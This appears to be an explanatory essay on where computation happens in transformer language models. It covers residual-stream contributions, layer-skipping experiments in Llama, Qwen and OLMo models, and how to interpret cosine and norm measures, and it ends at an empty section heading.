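# Where transformer computation happens: layer contributions, skipped layers and the role of the later layers

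## The residual stream and what it means for a layer to contribute

A transformer language model predicts the next piece of a text by passing the text through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each layer adds to a running vector called the residual stream, and the model makes its prediction from the vector that leaves the last layer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured these additions in two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3. Layers in the second half of the stack added much less than layers in the first half, most clearly in the Llama models. Skipping one of the later layers changed the prediction of the next word but hardly changed what the model computed for words further on in the text. The results leave open whether late layers build intermediate results that other computations use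 or only adjust the current prediction.

A standard transformer runs each layer once per word, so the number of layers limits how many steps it can perform in sequence before producing the next word. Extra layers seem to help. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 models from a public leaderboard and found that deeper ones score better, even after allowing for width. Researchers disagree about whether the extra layers help by making longer chains of computation possible. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested models on puzzles about family relations and found some signs that models use more layers for harder puzzles, though the evidence was limited in models without extra training on the task.

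### Tokens, positions and sublayers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. If each word counts as one token, the text "The capital of France is" has five tokens and therefore five positions. At each position, the model looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers it learned in training. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the stream has hundreds of numbers per position in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

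Each position has its own stream, and the model predicts the next token at each one. One pass over a finished text of 500 tokens therefore gives 500 predictions. When an experimenter intervenes on the model at some position, the "current token" is the one predicted at that position, and "future tokens" are those predicted at later positions.

A layer consists of two sublayers. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a set of weights over the positions it may draw on, takes a weighted sum of transformed copies of their vectors, and adds the result to the stream. Every layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, and their outputs are summed. The second sublayer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a small network that processes each position separately. In the example, attention could bring information from "France" and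 "capital" to the position of "is", and an MLP at that position could then use the combination to make "Paris" more probable.

### The update equations

Most of the models in this literature use the pre-norm design, in which each sublayer receives a normalized copy of the stream and adds its output to the unnormalized stream. Csordás and colleagues write layer $l$ as four steps:

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

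$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the stream that enters layer $l$, and $\hat{h}_l$ is the stream between the two sublayers. Norm rescales each position's vector to a standard size. The layer's contribution is what it adds to the stream, $c_l = a_l + m_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$, and its relative contribution is the length of $c_l$ divided by the length of $h_l$.

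Since every step is an addition, the whole stack unrolls into a sum. With $L$ layers numbered from 0, and the embedding as $h_0$,

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l).$$

The model then normalizes $h_L$ once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives one score (a logit) per vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The sum looks as if the layers worked side by side, but each contribution depends on all the earlier ones. With two layers, $h_2 = h_0 + c_0(h_0) + c_1(h_0 + c_0(h_0))$. The first layer's contribution appears twice, once as a term of its own and once inside the input of the second layer. Now suppose that an experimenter skips layer $s$, and let a bar mark quantities from the altered run. The final stream changes by

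$$\bar{h}_L - h_L = -c_s + \sum_{l>s} (\bar{c}_l - c_l).$$

The first term is the direct loss of what layer $s$ added. The sum after it is the total change in what the later layers add when their input lacks $c_s$. If this sum is close to zero, the later layers were making little use of layer $s$ on that text. The equation holds at each position separately. The term $-c_s$ drops out at positions where the experimenter skipped nothing, so any change there must come through the later layers.

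Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel between all layers. What one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless one of them removes it by adding its negative. Their account leaves out normalization to keep the algebra simple, but normalization may matter a good deal in large pre-norm models. The stream grows in magnitude with depth, so a contribution of fixed length makes up a smaller share of it in later layers. This is one possible explanation for weak late layers.

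### Routes from one position to another

In language models of this kind, a causal mask removes the attention weights on later positions, so position $k$ draws only on positions 1 to $k$ (*Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers*, 2024). The MLP does not mix positions. A change at one position and layer can therefore affect only higher layers, at that position and later ones. Curth and colleagues use this when they replace a single vector in the middle of a run with the corresponding vector from a different story. They then recompute only the vectors that the replacement can affect and check whether the final answer changes.

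According to *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026), information can move from one position to a later one in only two ways. The first is attention, which carries information upward because the stream that leaves a layer at one position is available to the next layer at later positions. The second is the generated token. The model turns its final vector into probabilities and picks a token, whose embedding enters the bottom of the stack at the next position. This second route carries far less information, since one choice out of 100,000 tokens carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 17 bits, while the stream it came from holds thousands of numbers.

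Suppose layer 60 of an 80-layer model, with layers numbered 0 to 79, produces a useful result at some position. At later positions, only layers 61 to 79 can read that result through attention, so the model has to compute it again if any of layers 0 to 60 needs it. No layer comes after layer 79, so its contribution affects only the current prediction. In any standard transformer, however it was trained, skipping the top layer at earlier positions of a fixed text has exactly zero effect on later predictions. The architecture therefore explains some decline in influence on future tokens toward the top of the stack, but it doesn't explain an abrupt decline halfway up, because dozens of layers still lie above that point.

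Most of the experiments run on existing text, so the model's predictions don't affect which tokens come next. When a model generates its own text, a late layer can change which token is chosen and so affect everything that follows. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, relies on this token route. Csordás and colleagues see it as a way around the limits of the layer stack, since each written step re-enters at the first layer, though only as discrete symbols.

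The one-way flow of information from lower layers to higher ones is a design choice. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) proposed a model in which attention at every layer draws on a summary of all layers at earlier positions. Lower layers can then use the results of higher ones, but the model has to process its training text token by token instead of all at once.

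### Refinement and reusable results

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the later layers are "mainly refining the final probability distribution rather than computing reusable sub-results". Skipping a layer should have different effects depending on which of these two roles it plays.

In the text "Anna has 3 boxes of 4 pens. She gives away 2 pens. Now she has", layer 50 might multiply 3 by 4 at the first "pens" and add a representation of 12 to the stream. That would be a reusable intermediate result if a later computation used it, for instance if attention carried it to the end of the text and a higher layer subtracted 2. Skipping layer 50 at the first "pens" should then disturb the prediction after "Now she has". Alternatively, layer 50 might only refine the prediction of the token after "pens", making a full stop more probable and a comma less so. Skipping the layer there would then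 change the probabilities for that punctuation mark but not the predictions for the rest of the text.

To tell these apart, Csordás and colleagues pick a position at random, skip a layer there and at every earlier position, and measure changes only at later positions. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) adopts the method and describes it as a direct test of whether later predictions reuse computations from earlier tokens.

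However, the test misses results that are used only by higher layers at the same position. Suppose one layer did the multiplication at "has", the last token of the text, and the next layer did the subtraction there. The answer would depend on the intermediate 12, but no future token would be affected. An effect limited to the current token therefore does not establish that a layer is only doing refinement. That also requires checking whether skipping the layer changes what the higher layers at that position add, which is the sum in the skipping equation above. Csordás and colleagues measure this in a separate version of the experiment.

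Skipping a layer can also have a small effect because another layer supplies the same information, or because the skipped layer matters only on rare inputs. Since a layer may matter only rarely, Csordás and colleagues report the largest change over all positions and prompts instead of the average.

### Earlier versions of the question

The same puzzle came up in image recognition before transformers existed. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers whose modules also add their output to a running total. Data can pass through each module or around it, so a network of $n$ modules contains $2^n$ paths, and deleting one module leaves half of them intact. Deleting almost any single module from a 54-module network had no noticeable effect, but a conventional 15-layer network without bypasses fell to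 chance level when it lost any layer. Nearly all of the training signal came through paths of 5 to 17 modules, and Veit and colleagues concluded that the deep network behaves much like a collection of shallow ones. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, then proposed that the first layers tend to learn new representations and the higher ones to refine them, which is close to the division of labour now under debate. These networks classify a whole image at once and predict no later tokens, so neither result bears on reuse across positions. For language models, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, which shows what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. A year later, Elhage and colleagues described layers as communicating through a shared stream. They developed this account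 on models with at most two layers and no MLPs, so it was still an open question whether the upper half of an 80-layer model uses the stream to communicate.

### Cosine similarity and KL divergence

Two measures come up in nearly all of the experiments. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction). If the stream is (3, 4), which has length 5, a layer that adds (−3, 0) has a cosine similarity of −9/(5 × 3) = −0.6 with the stream and leaves (0, 4), erasing the first component. A layer that adds (0.6, 0.8) has similarity 1 and only lengthens the stream. A layer that adds (−4, 3) has similarity 0 and adds a direction that the stream did not contain. According to Csordás and colleagues, negative values suggest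 erasing, positive values suggest strengthening, and values near zero suggest new information. They caution that a layer that erases one feature while writing another will show only the erasing.

The streams before and after a layer are nearly always similar, because they share every term of the sum but one. Suppose, leaving out the embedding, that 50 layers have each added a vector of the same length, all perpendicular to one another. The streams before and after a 51st such addition have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{50/51}$, or about 0.99, even though the new vector is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, prove a related result for a score that counts how many distinct states a stream passes through. The score stays below 2 at any depth, even when no layer repeats anything from another. They warn against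 reading similar streams as proof that a model wastes its layers. Comparing the layer's contribution with the stream, as in the example with (3, 4), avoids this problem.

KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) compares two probability distributions over the same tokens:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

The KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $Q$ gives less probability to tokens that are likely under $P$. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, the final prediction $P$ is (0.9, 0.1), and the prediction $Q$ from an intermediate layer is (0.6, 0.4). The divergence is 0.9 ln 1.5 + 0.1 ln 0.25, or about 0.23. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.31, so the order has to be stated. Both distributions rank the same token first, so a model that always picks the most probable token would output the same token from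 either, even though the layers in between changed the probabilities.

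## How much each layer changes the residual stream

Csordás and colleagues first compared the length of each layer's output with the length of the residual stream it is added to. They ran Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, on ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. They chose maths because earlier experiments on skipping and swapping layers had found that language models were robust on most tasks but fragile on maths. This fits the intuition that solving a word problem requires building one result on another, so if late layers build reusable results on any task, they are likely to do so on maths.

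For layer $l$ there are three relative contributions, one for attention, one for the MLP and one for the layer as a whole:

$$r_l^{\text{attn}} = \frac{\|a_l\|}{\|h_l\|}, \qquad r_l^{\text{MLP}} = \frac{\|m_l\|}{\|\hat{h}_l\|}, \qquad r_l = \frac{\|a_l + m_l\|}{\|h_l\|}.$$

The corresponding cosines are $\cos(a_l, h_l)$, $\cos(m_l, \hat{h}_l)$ and $\cos(a_l + m_l, h_l)$. A relative contribution can exceed 1, most easily in the earliest layers, where the residual stream holds little more than the embedding. Csordás and colleagues cut off some of their plots at 1.5 to keep the other values legible.

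In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative contributions stay fairly steady through the first half of the layers. They drop sharply near the middle and remain low until the last few layers, where they rise again. The drop is largest for attention. Only attention carries results to later positions within the model, so its smaller contributions in the upper half give later positions less opportunity to use results computed there, though a small addition could still carry an important result.

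The cosine changes sign at about the same depth. It is mostly negative below the middle, which suggests that those layers erase some of what is in the residual stream, and positive above it, which suggests that later layers strengthen what is already there. Neither measure determines the other, so the fact that both change at about the same depth is the main reason to think that something about the computation changes halfway through the model.

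### What accumulation alone predicts

Some decline needs no special explanation. Suppose that every layer adds a vector of the same length $b$, perpendicular to everything already in the stream. Squared lengths then add up, so

$$\|h_l\|^2 = \|h_0\|^2 + l\,b^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_l = \frac{b}{\sqrt{\|h_0\|^2 + l\,b^2}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}$$

once the accumulated contributions outweigh the embedding. In an 80-layer model this gives a relative contribution of about 0.22 at layer 20, 0.16 at layer 40 and 0.13 at layer 60. The average is 0.28 over layers 1 to 40 and 0.13 over layers 41 to 79. The second half would therefore contribute less than half as much as the first, in relative terms, in a model where every layer adds exactly the same amount.

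So comparing the two halves is weak evidence by itself, and the shape of the curve is much better evidence. The baseline falls smoothly, by only 5% between layers 38 and 42. Llama 3.1 70B also departs from the baseline in the first half, where contributions hold steady while the baseline halves between layers 10 and 40. Either the layers add longer vectors as the stream grows, or they keep the stream from growing by erasing part of it.

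The residual stream grows with depth in older models such as GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. In measurements from 2023, it grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which makes the stream vector almost five times as long over that stretch. Attention and MLP outputs grow at about the same rate, so their size relative to the stream stays roughly constant, although attention outputs begin to fall behind around layer 30. Much of the growth seems to come from the weights. The matrices that determine what attention writes get larger with depth at about the same rate as attention outputs, and the outputs of the MLPs in layers 30 to 43 grow exponentially from layer to layer even when their inputs are random vectors of a standard size.

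One explanation is that erasing is hard in a pre-norm model. To erase a feature exactly, a layer has to add its negative at the right length, but the layer reads only a normalized copy of the stream, which doesn't preserve the original length. It is easier to write new information a few percent larger than the old, so that the old becomes a smaller share of the stream. This explanation can't be complete, because the stream gets shorter over part of the stack in some models from the research group EleutherAI, which requires layers to cancel some of the stream's contents. Those models may have learned to predict the stream's length well enough to cancel them.

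Constant exponential growth gives a flat line of relative contributions, and equal additions give a gentle slope. Neither gives a step.

Dotzel (2024) measured a residual ratio for individual layers and tokens in OPT, a family of open models from Meta, on 256-token passages from Wikipedia, and found that the ratios tend to be lower in larger models. Larger models usually have more layers, and under the $1/\sqrt{l}$ baseline the average relative contribution is 0.35 in a 24-layer model and 0.19 in a 96-layer one. Added depth alone could therefore lower the ratios by roughly that much.

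### Length and direction together

The relative contribution and the cosine together fix how much a layer lengthens the stream. Writing $r$ for the relative contribution of the whole layer and $\cos\theta$ for its cosine with the stream,

$$\frac{\|h_{l+1}\|}{\|h_l\|} = \sqrt{1 + 2r\cos\theta + r^2}.$$

The following values are illustrations and not measurements. Each entry is the factor by which the stream's length changes.

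| Relative contribution | Cosine −0.15 | Cosine 0 | Cosine +0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.000 | 1.044 | 1.086 |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 1.005 | 1.020 |

A layer whose cosine equals $-r/2$ leaves the stream's length unchanged, no matter how much it changes the direction. So many layers with large contributions and slightly negative cosines can keep changing the stream without lengthening it. Layers that contribute a third as much, with slightly positive cosines, lengthen it by 2% each, and forty of them in a row would more than double its length. The stream can therefore grow faster in the half of the network where each layer changes it less.

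By the same formula, the older figure of 4.5% growth per layer in GPT-2 XL would require a relative contribution of 0.30 if contributions were perpendicular to the stream, but only 0.045 if they pointed exactly along it. The sublayer outputs in GPT-2 XL are too short to produce this growth if they are all perpendicular, so they must point partly along the stream or along each other. Llama 3.1 70B seems to differ, since its cosines are negative in the first half of the model.

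The change of sign in Llama could lower the relative contributions even if no layer added less. Suppose that all contributions have length 1, that the stream has stayed at length 3 through the first half, and that the cosine then jumps from −0.17 to +0.15. As the stream grows, the relative contribution falls from 0.33 to 0.23 after five layers and 0.18 after ten. This bends the curve fairly noticeably, but the relative contribution takes ten layers to fall by almost half.

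A layer with relative contribution $r$ can lengthen the stream by a factor of at most $1 + r$, and only if its contribution points in exactly the same direction as the stream. If $r$ is 0.3 at one layer and 0.15 at the next, the second layer's contribution must be at least 35% shorter than the first's in absolute terms. The fewer layers a drop spans, the less of it the growth of the stream can explain. In a model with a sharp drop, the layers past the middle must be writing shorter vectors, and explaining the drop requires explaining why training produced them. The leading proposals concern the variance of the stream and how normalization scales with depth.

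### Other models

Csordás and colleagues repeated the measurements on GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126. They found a sharp drop near the middle of both, again with an exception for the last few layers. The drop comes at a later layer in deeper models. If it came after a fixed number of steps that a language model needs before predicting, it should appear at a similar layer number in all three models.

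Alibaba's Qwen 3 models fit the pattern less well. In the 8B and 14B versions, the later layers' contributions drop less than in Llama, especially in the 14B. Qwen 3 32B doesn't follow the pattern, since all of its layers contribute sizeably and the early ones contribute less than the late ones. Size alone can't account for this, because both smaller and larger Llama models show the drop. The two families also differ in training data, training procedure and architectural details, and the measurements don't separate the effects of these differences.

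The cosines vary less between models than the lengths do. Csordás and colleagues found a pattern of cosines consistent with Llama 3.1 70B's in every Llama and Qwen model they tested. This includes Qwen 3 32B, even though its late layers make long contributions. Skipping those layers has only weak effects on future tokens, as in the other models, so in at least one model the late contributions are large even though later positions make little use of them.

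Csordás and colleagues added OLMo 2, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, in the October 2025 version of their paper. They report for Llama, Qwen and OLMo 2 together that layers in the second half are weaker, with a clear transition between the halves. The pattern is weaker in the Qwen models and has an exception there, so this combined summary doesn't show how sharp the drop is in OLMo 2.

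OLMo 2 is an informative addition because it is not a pre-norm model. According to the documentation from Hugging Face, which hosts the models, OLMo 2 applies its normalization after the attention and MLP sublayers and not before them. The attention step is then

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Attention}_l(h_l)),$$

and the MLP step has the same form. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned number, called a gain. If all the gains were 1 and the stream had 4,096 numbers per position, every sublayer would add a vector of length $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, whatever the text. This comes close to the equal additions of the baseline. Real gains differ from 1, so training can still make some layers write longer vectors than others, but a layer has little freedom to write a long vector on one input and a short one on another. If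 OLMo 2 has a true step, then it must come mostly from the learned gains. A step there would also show that late layers can weaken in a model whose sublayers do not read a normalized copy of the stream.

### From small to unimportant

A small contribution does not necessarily mean that the layer does little. There are several reasons for this, some involving the cosine and others the length.

A layer can add new information even when its output has a negative cosine with the stream. Suppose the stream is (3, 4, 0) and a layer adds (−3, 0, 4), which leaves (0, 4, 4). The layer has erased the first component and written a larger third one, yet the cosine between its output and the original stream is −9/25, or −0.36. The negative values in the first half of Llama are therefore compatible with a lot of new computation there, and Csordás and colleagues interpret that half as the one that builds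 features.

The positive values in the second half are ambiguous too, because strengthening an existing feature and writing a new one can give similar cosines. Suppose the stream consists of 100 perpendicular features, each of length 1, so that its length is 10. If a layer doubles one of these features, its output has a cosine of 0.1 with the stream. If it writes an entirely new feature, the cosine is 0. A mixture of some strengthening and a lot of new writing would give a small positive average.

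Superposition makes the difference even less clear. Many researchers think that language models store more features than the stream has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A new feature then overlaps slightly with many old ones, so its cosine with the stream may not be zero. Chance overlaps are small in a wide model. In Llama 3.1 70B, whose stream has 8,192 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01. But the streams of real models occupy a narrow range of directions, which is how Csordás and colleagues explain the cosines close to 1 that they find between the streams at neighbouring layers.

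A few coordinates with very large values can dominate the stream's length and make relative contributions small. Suppose one coordinate of an 8,192-dimensional stream holds 100 and each of the others holds about 0.5, so that the others together have length 45. If a layer adds a vector of length 13.6 spread over those others, its relative contribution is 0.12, although it changes that part of the stream by 30%. If the large value first appeared at layer 40, relative contributions would drop there even if no layer changed what it wrote. The stream's length can also differ greatly between positions. In GPT-2 XL, the stream at the first position, which holds a marker for the start of the text, grows enormously in the early layers and then follows a curve unlike that of any ordinary token, so the 2023 figure of 4.5% excludes that position. Measuring relative contributions without the largest coordinates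 would show whether the step in Llama remains.

A contribution's effect also depends on whether it lies in directions that the rest of the model uses. A short vector can change the prediction substantially if it lies along the direction that separates two likely tokens in the output matrix. Suppose the final stream has length 100 and a late layer has added a vector of length 1, a relative contribution of 0.01. Normalization scales the stream to a length of about 90 (the square root of 8,192) and the late layer's part to about 0.9. If the output matrix's weight on that direction is 4 higher for one token than for another, the gap between their scores changes by 3.6 and the odds between them by a factor of 37. A vector thirty times as long, in directions to which the output matrix gives no weight, would change the prediction only through the normalization. Late layers that refine the current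 prediction could therefore do so with very short contributions.

Other layers can also amplify a short contribution. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) proved that there is no lower limit to how small an essential contribution can be. They score a layer by one minus the cosine similarity between its input and its output, a common measure in work on removing layers. This score is more like the relative contribution than the cosine between contribution and stream. For a short perpendicular contribution, it is about $r^2/2$, or 0.005 when $r$ is 0.1. For any dataset without repeated inputs and any positive number, however small, they show how to construct a transformer that gets every answer right and has a middle layer with exactly that score, the lowest of any layer. Removing that layer makes every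 answer wrong. In the construction, later layers magnify the slight change this layer makes, while the other layers have high scores because they make large changes in dimensions that don't affect the answer.

Training might not produce such a model even though one provably exists, so Hinostroza and colleagues also removed single layers from three trained models, Pythia, Mistral and the first OLMo (the predecessor of OLMo 2), and measured accuracy on ten datasets. Layer 16 of OLMo, near the middle of the stack, has a very low score, but removing it cut average accuracy by 66% and brought the model down to chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Over the 28 middle layers of each model, the correlation between the score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. As expected, removing layers that change the stream more tends to reduce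 accuracy more, but the correlation is weak. They left out the first two and last two layers, which are easy to recognize as important, and including them might well have made the measure look better.

These results are strong evidence against ranking individual layers by the size of the change they make. They are weaker evidence against the broad contrast between the halves of Llama, where dozens of neighbouring layers weaken together and it would take many cases like OLMo's layer 16 to offset the contrast. Hinostroza and colleagues removed each layer at every position at once, so the damage in OLMo could come from losing something that later positions needed or from harm to the prediction at the final position alone.

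## What happens when one layer is skipped

Removing a layer's contribution and running the model again is a more direct test of whether the layer matters. Csordás and colleagues did this one layer at a time in Llama and Qwen models, and measured how much each removal changed the model's predictions and the contributions of later layers.

### The intervention step by step

The experimenter first runs the model normally and records what every layer adds at every position. In a second run on the same text, the layers below layer $s$ work as usual. The experimenter then sets the stream after layer $s$ equal to the stream before it, $\bar{h}_{s+1} = \bar{h}_s$, so that layer $s$ adds nothing. The layers above run on the altered stream. Each of them receives a stream that lacks $c_s$ and that also carries any changes the layers in between have made in response. For each later layer $l$, the relative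 change in its contribution is

$$D(s, l) = \frac{\|c_l - \bar{c}_l\|}{\|c_l\|}.$$

If $D$ is 0, layer $l$ adds exactly what it added before. If $D$ is 1, the change is as long as the original contribution, as happens when the layer stops adding anything. If the layer adds the exact opposite of its usual vector, $D$ is 2. Csordás and colleagues cut off their plots at 1, so a contribution that vanishes looks the same in them as one that reverses.

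This example uses a stream with two numbers per position and leaves out normalization. The stream enters layer $s$ as (4, 0), and layer $s$ adds (0, 2). The next layer adds the stream's second number to the first and always adds 1 to the second. The layer after that adds half of the first number to the second.

| | Normal run | Layer $s$ skipped | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer $s$ adds | (0, 2) | nothing | |
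| Layer $s+1$ adds | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.89 |
| Layer $s+2$ adds | (0, 3) | (0, 2) | 0.33 |
| Final stream | (6, 6) | (4, 3) | |

Layer $s+1$ adds a vector of length $\sqrt{5}$ in the normal run. Skipping layer $s$ changes that vector by (2, 0), a relative change of $2/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.89. Layer $s+2$ reads only the first number, which layer $s$ never writes to. The contribution of layer $s+2$ still changes by a third, because the skip changes what layer $s+1$ adds to that number.

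In a real model, this calculation gives a separate value for every position in every prompt. Csordás and colleagues keep the largest value. If a skip changes a later contribution by 0.9 at one token in 200 and by 0.01 at all the others, the maximum is 0.9 and the average is about 0.014. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of intervention but averages over positions. The average describes a typical token better, but it can miss a result that the model uses only occasionally.

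Csordás and colleagues measure the change in predictions as the Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities, $\|y - \bar{y}\|_2$, and again take the maximum. If a skip changes the probabilities of three tokens from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the distance is 0.28. The largest possible value is $\sqrt{2}$, which occurs when all the probability moves from one token to another.

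### Skipping a layer at every position

The first version of the experiment both skips the layer and measures the effects at all positions. Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B strongly affects the contributions of later layers, while layers in the second half hardly affect one another. But each late layer still matters about as much for the output as an early one.

The two results are consistent because, when a late layer is skipped, nearly all of the effect on the prediction comes directly from losing that layer's own contribution. Much more of an early layer's effect comes through other layers. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers performs mostly independent but important computations.

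This version can also detect chains of steps at a single position, which tests on future tokens miss. The weak effects among late layers are evidence against such chains, at least on the sampled prompts.

Csordás and colleagues point out that if late layers work independently of one another, the stream must already hold everything they need at the same time, so its width may limit what the model can do.

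The experiment supports the claim that late layers build little on other late layers. They still depend on the first half, since skipping a layer there changes the contributions of later layers. This is narrower than the paper's stated conclusion, that in the second half the models "do not build further on intermediate representations computed in earlier layers".

Because the output measure uses probabilities and takes the maximum, it favours positions where no token is clearly the most likely. A shift of 0.5 in the gap between two tokens' scores gives a distance of 0.17 when the tokens are equally likely, but less than 0.01 when one already has a probability of 99%. Skipping almost any layer can change a close prediction somewhere in ten word problems. The output result therefore shows that late layers affect the predictions, but it is weaker evidence that they matter as much as early layers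 on a typical token.

### Measuring only future tokens

In the second version, Csordás and colleagues skip layer $s$ only up to a sampled position and take both measurements after it.

Skipping layer 50 at all the earlier positions is a stricter test than skipping it at one, because if the layer wrote the same result at several earlier words, this removes every copy. However, layer 50 still runs at the later positions and can compute the result again there from information that the lower layers provide. The test therefore shows whether the model depends on reusing the earlier result.

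Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B changes both the contributions of the layers above it and the predictions at later positions, while skipping one in the second half has little effect on either at those positions. This is the main evidence that later positions do not use results computed in the late layers.

The paper's abstract says that skipping second-half layers "has a much smaller effect on future computations and output predictions". For output predictions, this is true only of future tokens. When the current token is included, late layers have about as much effect as early ones. The experiment therefore does not show that a model would predict the next word almost as well with any one late layer skipped, though the abstract alone could give that impression.

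### Which layers use a contribution directly

When the effect of a skip spreads through the whole stack, a large value of $D(s, l)$ does not mean that layer $l$ itself used what layer $s$ wrote. In the two-number example, layer $s+2$ changed only because layer $s+1$ had changed. A third version of the experiment removes such indirect effects. It takes the recorded stream from the normal run, subtracts the contribution of layer $s$ from the input of one later layer, and measures the change in that layer's own contribution:

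$$D_{\text{local}}(s, l) = \frac{\|c_l(h_l) - c_l(h_l - c_s)\|}{\|c_l(h_l)\|}.$$

No other layer receives the change. In the example, layer $s+1$ keeps its value of 0.89. Layer $s+2$ now receives (6, 1) instead of (6, 3). It uses only the 6, so its value falls from 0.33 to 0.

Csordás and colleagues ran this version both for all tokens and for future tokens only. The future-token version can show an effect only if layer $l$'s own attention carries some of layer $s$'s output to a later position. Their maps have one cell for each pair of layers, and brighter cells mean stronger effects. The maps show sparse bright spots, which the researchers interpret as mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, such as induction heads.

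Induction heads are pairs of attention heads that continue repeated text. The first head, in a lower layer, marks each position with the token that came before it. The second, in a higher layer, attends to a position whose mark matches the current token and copies that position's token into the prediction. If "Anna Lee" appears early in a text, the pair makes "Lee" more likely after the next "Anna". The second head depends on what the first one wrote at an earlier position, which is the kind of reuse the experiment should detect. Interacting layers on the maps are not always close together, so looking only at neighbouring layers would miss some of these mechanisms.

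The bright spots also help check the method, because if every cell were dark, the intervention might be too weak to detect anything. A dark cell is still ambiguous when several layers have written parts of the same information, because this version removes only one part at a time.

### Results in other models

In Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, as in the 70B model, skipping a late layer changes later layers' contributions at future positions less than skipping an early one does. It also changes future predictions less. This difference therefore holds in models with 32, 80 and 126 layers, although all three come from one family and share most of their design.

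Csordás and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a version trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. They say in one place that this training has no influence on the pattern, and in another that it seems to make all layers somewhat more important for future predictions. The difference between the halves is still large. The instruction-tuned model matters more in practice because people mostly use models in that form.

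The contrast is less pronounced in Qwen 3, but Csordás and colleagues still find it in the 8B and 14B models. In Qwen 3 32B, which has 64 layers, the early layers instead seem to make little use of what other early layers wrote at previous positions. They add information to the residual stream, and the model starts to combine information across positions only around layer 40. From there on, all the earlier layers seem to matter. In the local version of the experiment, a single layer brings most of the features from earlier layers to future tokens at once.

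So Qwen 3 32B does some of its most important combining of information across positions after the midpoint of the stack. That contradicts a simple division in which the first half combines information and the second half refines the prediction. But its late layers, like those of the other models, still have reduced effects on predictions at later positions. Both can be true because a layer can collect results from earlier positions without producing anything that later positions need.

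### How much decline the architecture explains

In an 80-layer model, later layers should have less influence on future tokens simply because fewer attention sublayers remain above them. Two simple assumptions give rough estimates of this decline. Under the first, a layer's effect on future tokens is proportional to the number of layers above it. Under the second, each higher layer has an independent 10% chance of using the layer's result, and one use is enough to affect future tokens. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

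| Layer skipped | Layers above it | Effect relative to layer 0, if proportional | Chance of at least one use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59 | 0.75 | >0.99 |
| 40 | 39 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 19 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| 75 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| 79 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the proportional assumption, layers in the first half have on average three times the effect of layers in the second half, even though all layers are equally useful. Comparing the halves' averages therefore gives only weak evidence that they differ in usefulness. The second assumption seems closer to an experiment that reports maxima, and it puts almost all of the decline in the last quarter of the layers. Neither assumption produces a sharp fall in the middle. Between layers 38 and 42, the expected effect drops by 10% under the proportional assumption and by less than 1% under the second.

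The measurements between pairs of layers allow a fairer comparison. Information can travel from layer 10 to layer 20 by as many routes as from layer 60 to layer 70, so the number of layers above can't explain a difference between those two pairs. If the contrast disappeared among pairs with equal gaps, the architecture would be enough to explain it and the finding would be much less interesting. I expect much of the contrast to remain, because late layers also have weak effects on one another when the measurement includes the current token, where results can pass between layers without attention.

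Counting layers also treats all attention sublayers alike, although attention contributes much less in the upper half of Llama. Perhaps late layers produce useful results, but the attention above them carries too little for later positions to benefit. The model would still not be reusing those results, but to fix this, training would have to strengthen the attention that reads them as well as the layers that write them.

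### Large removals and unusual inputs

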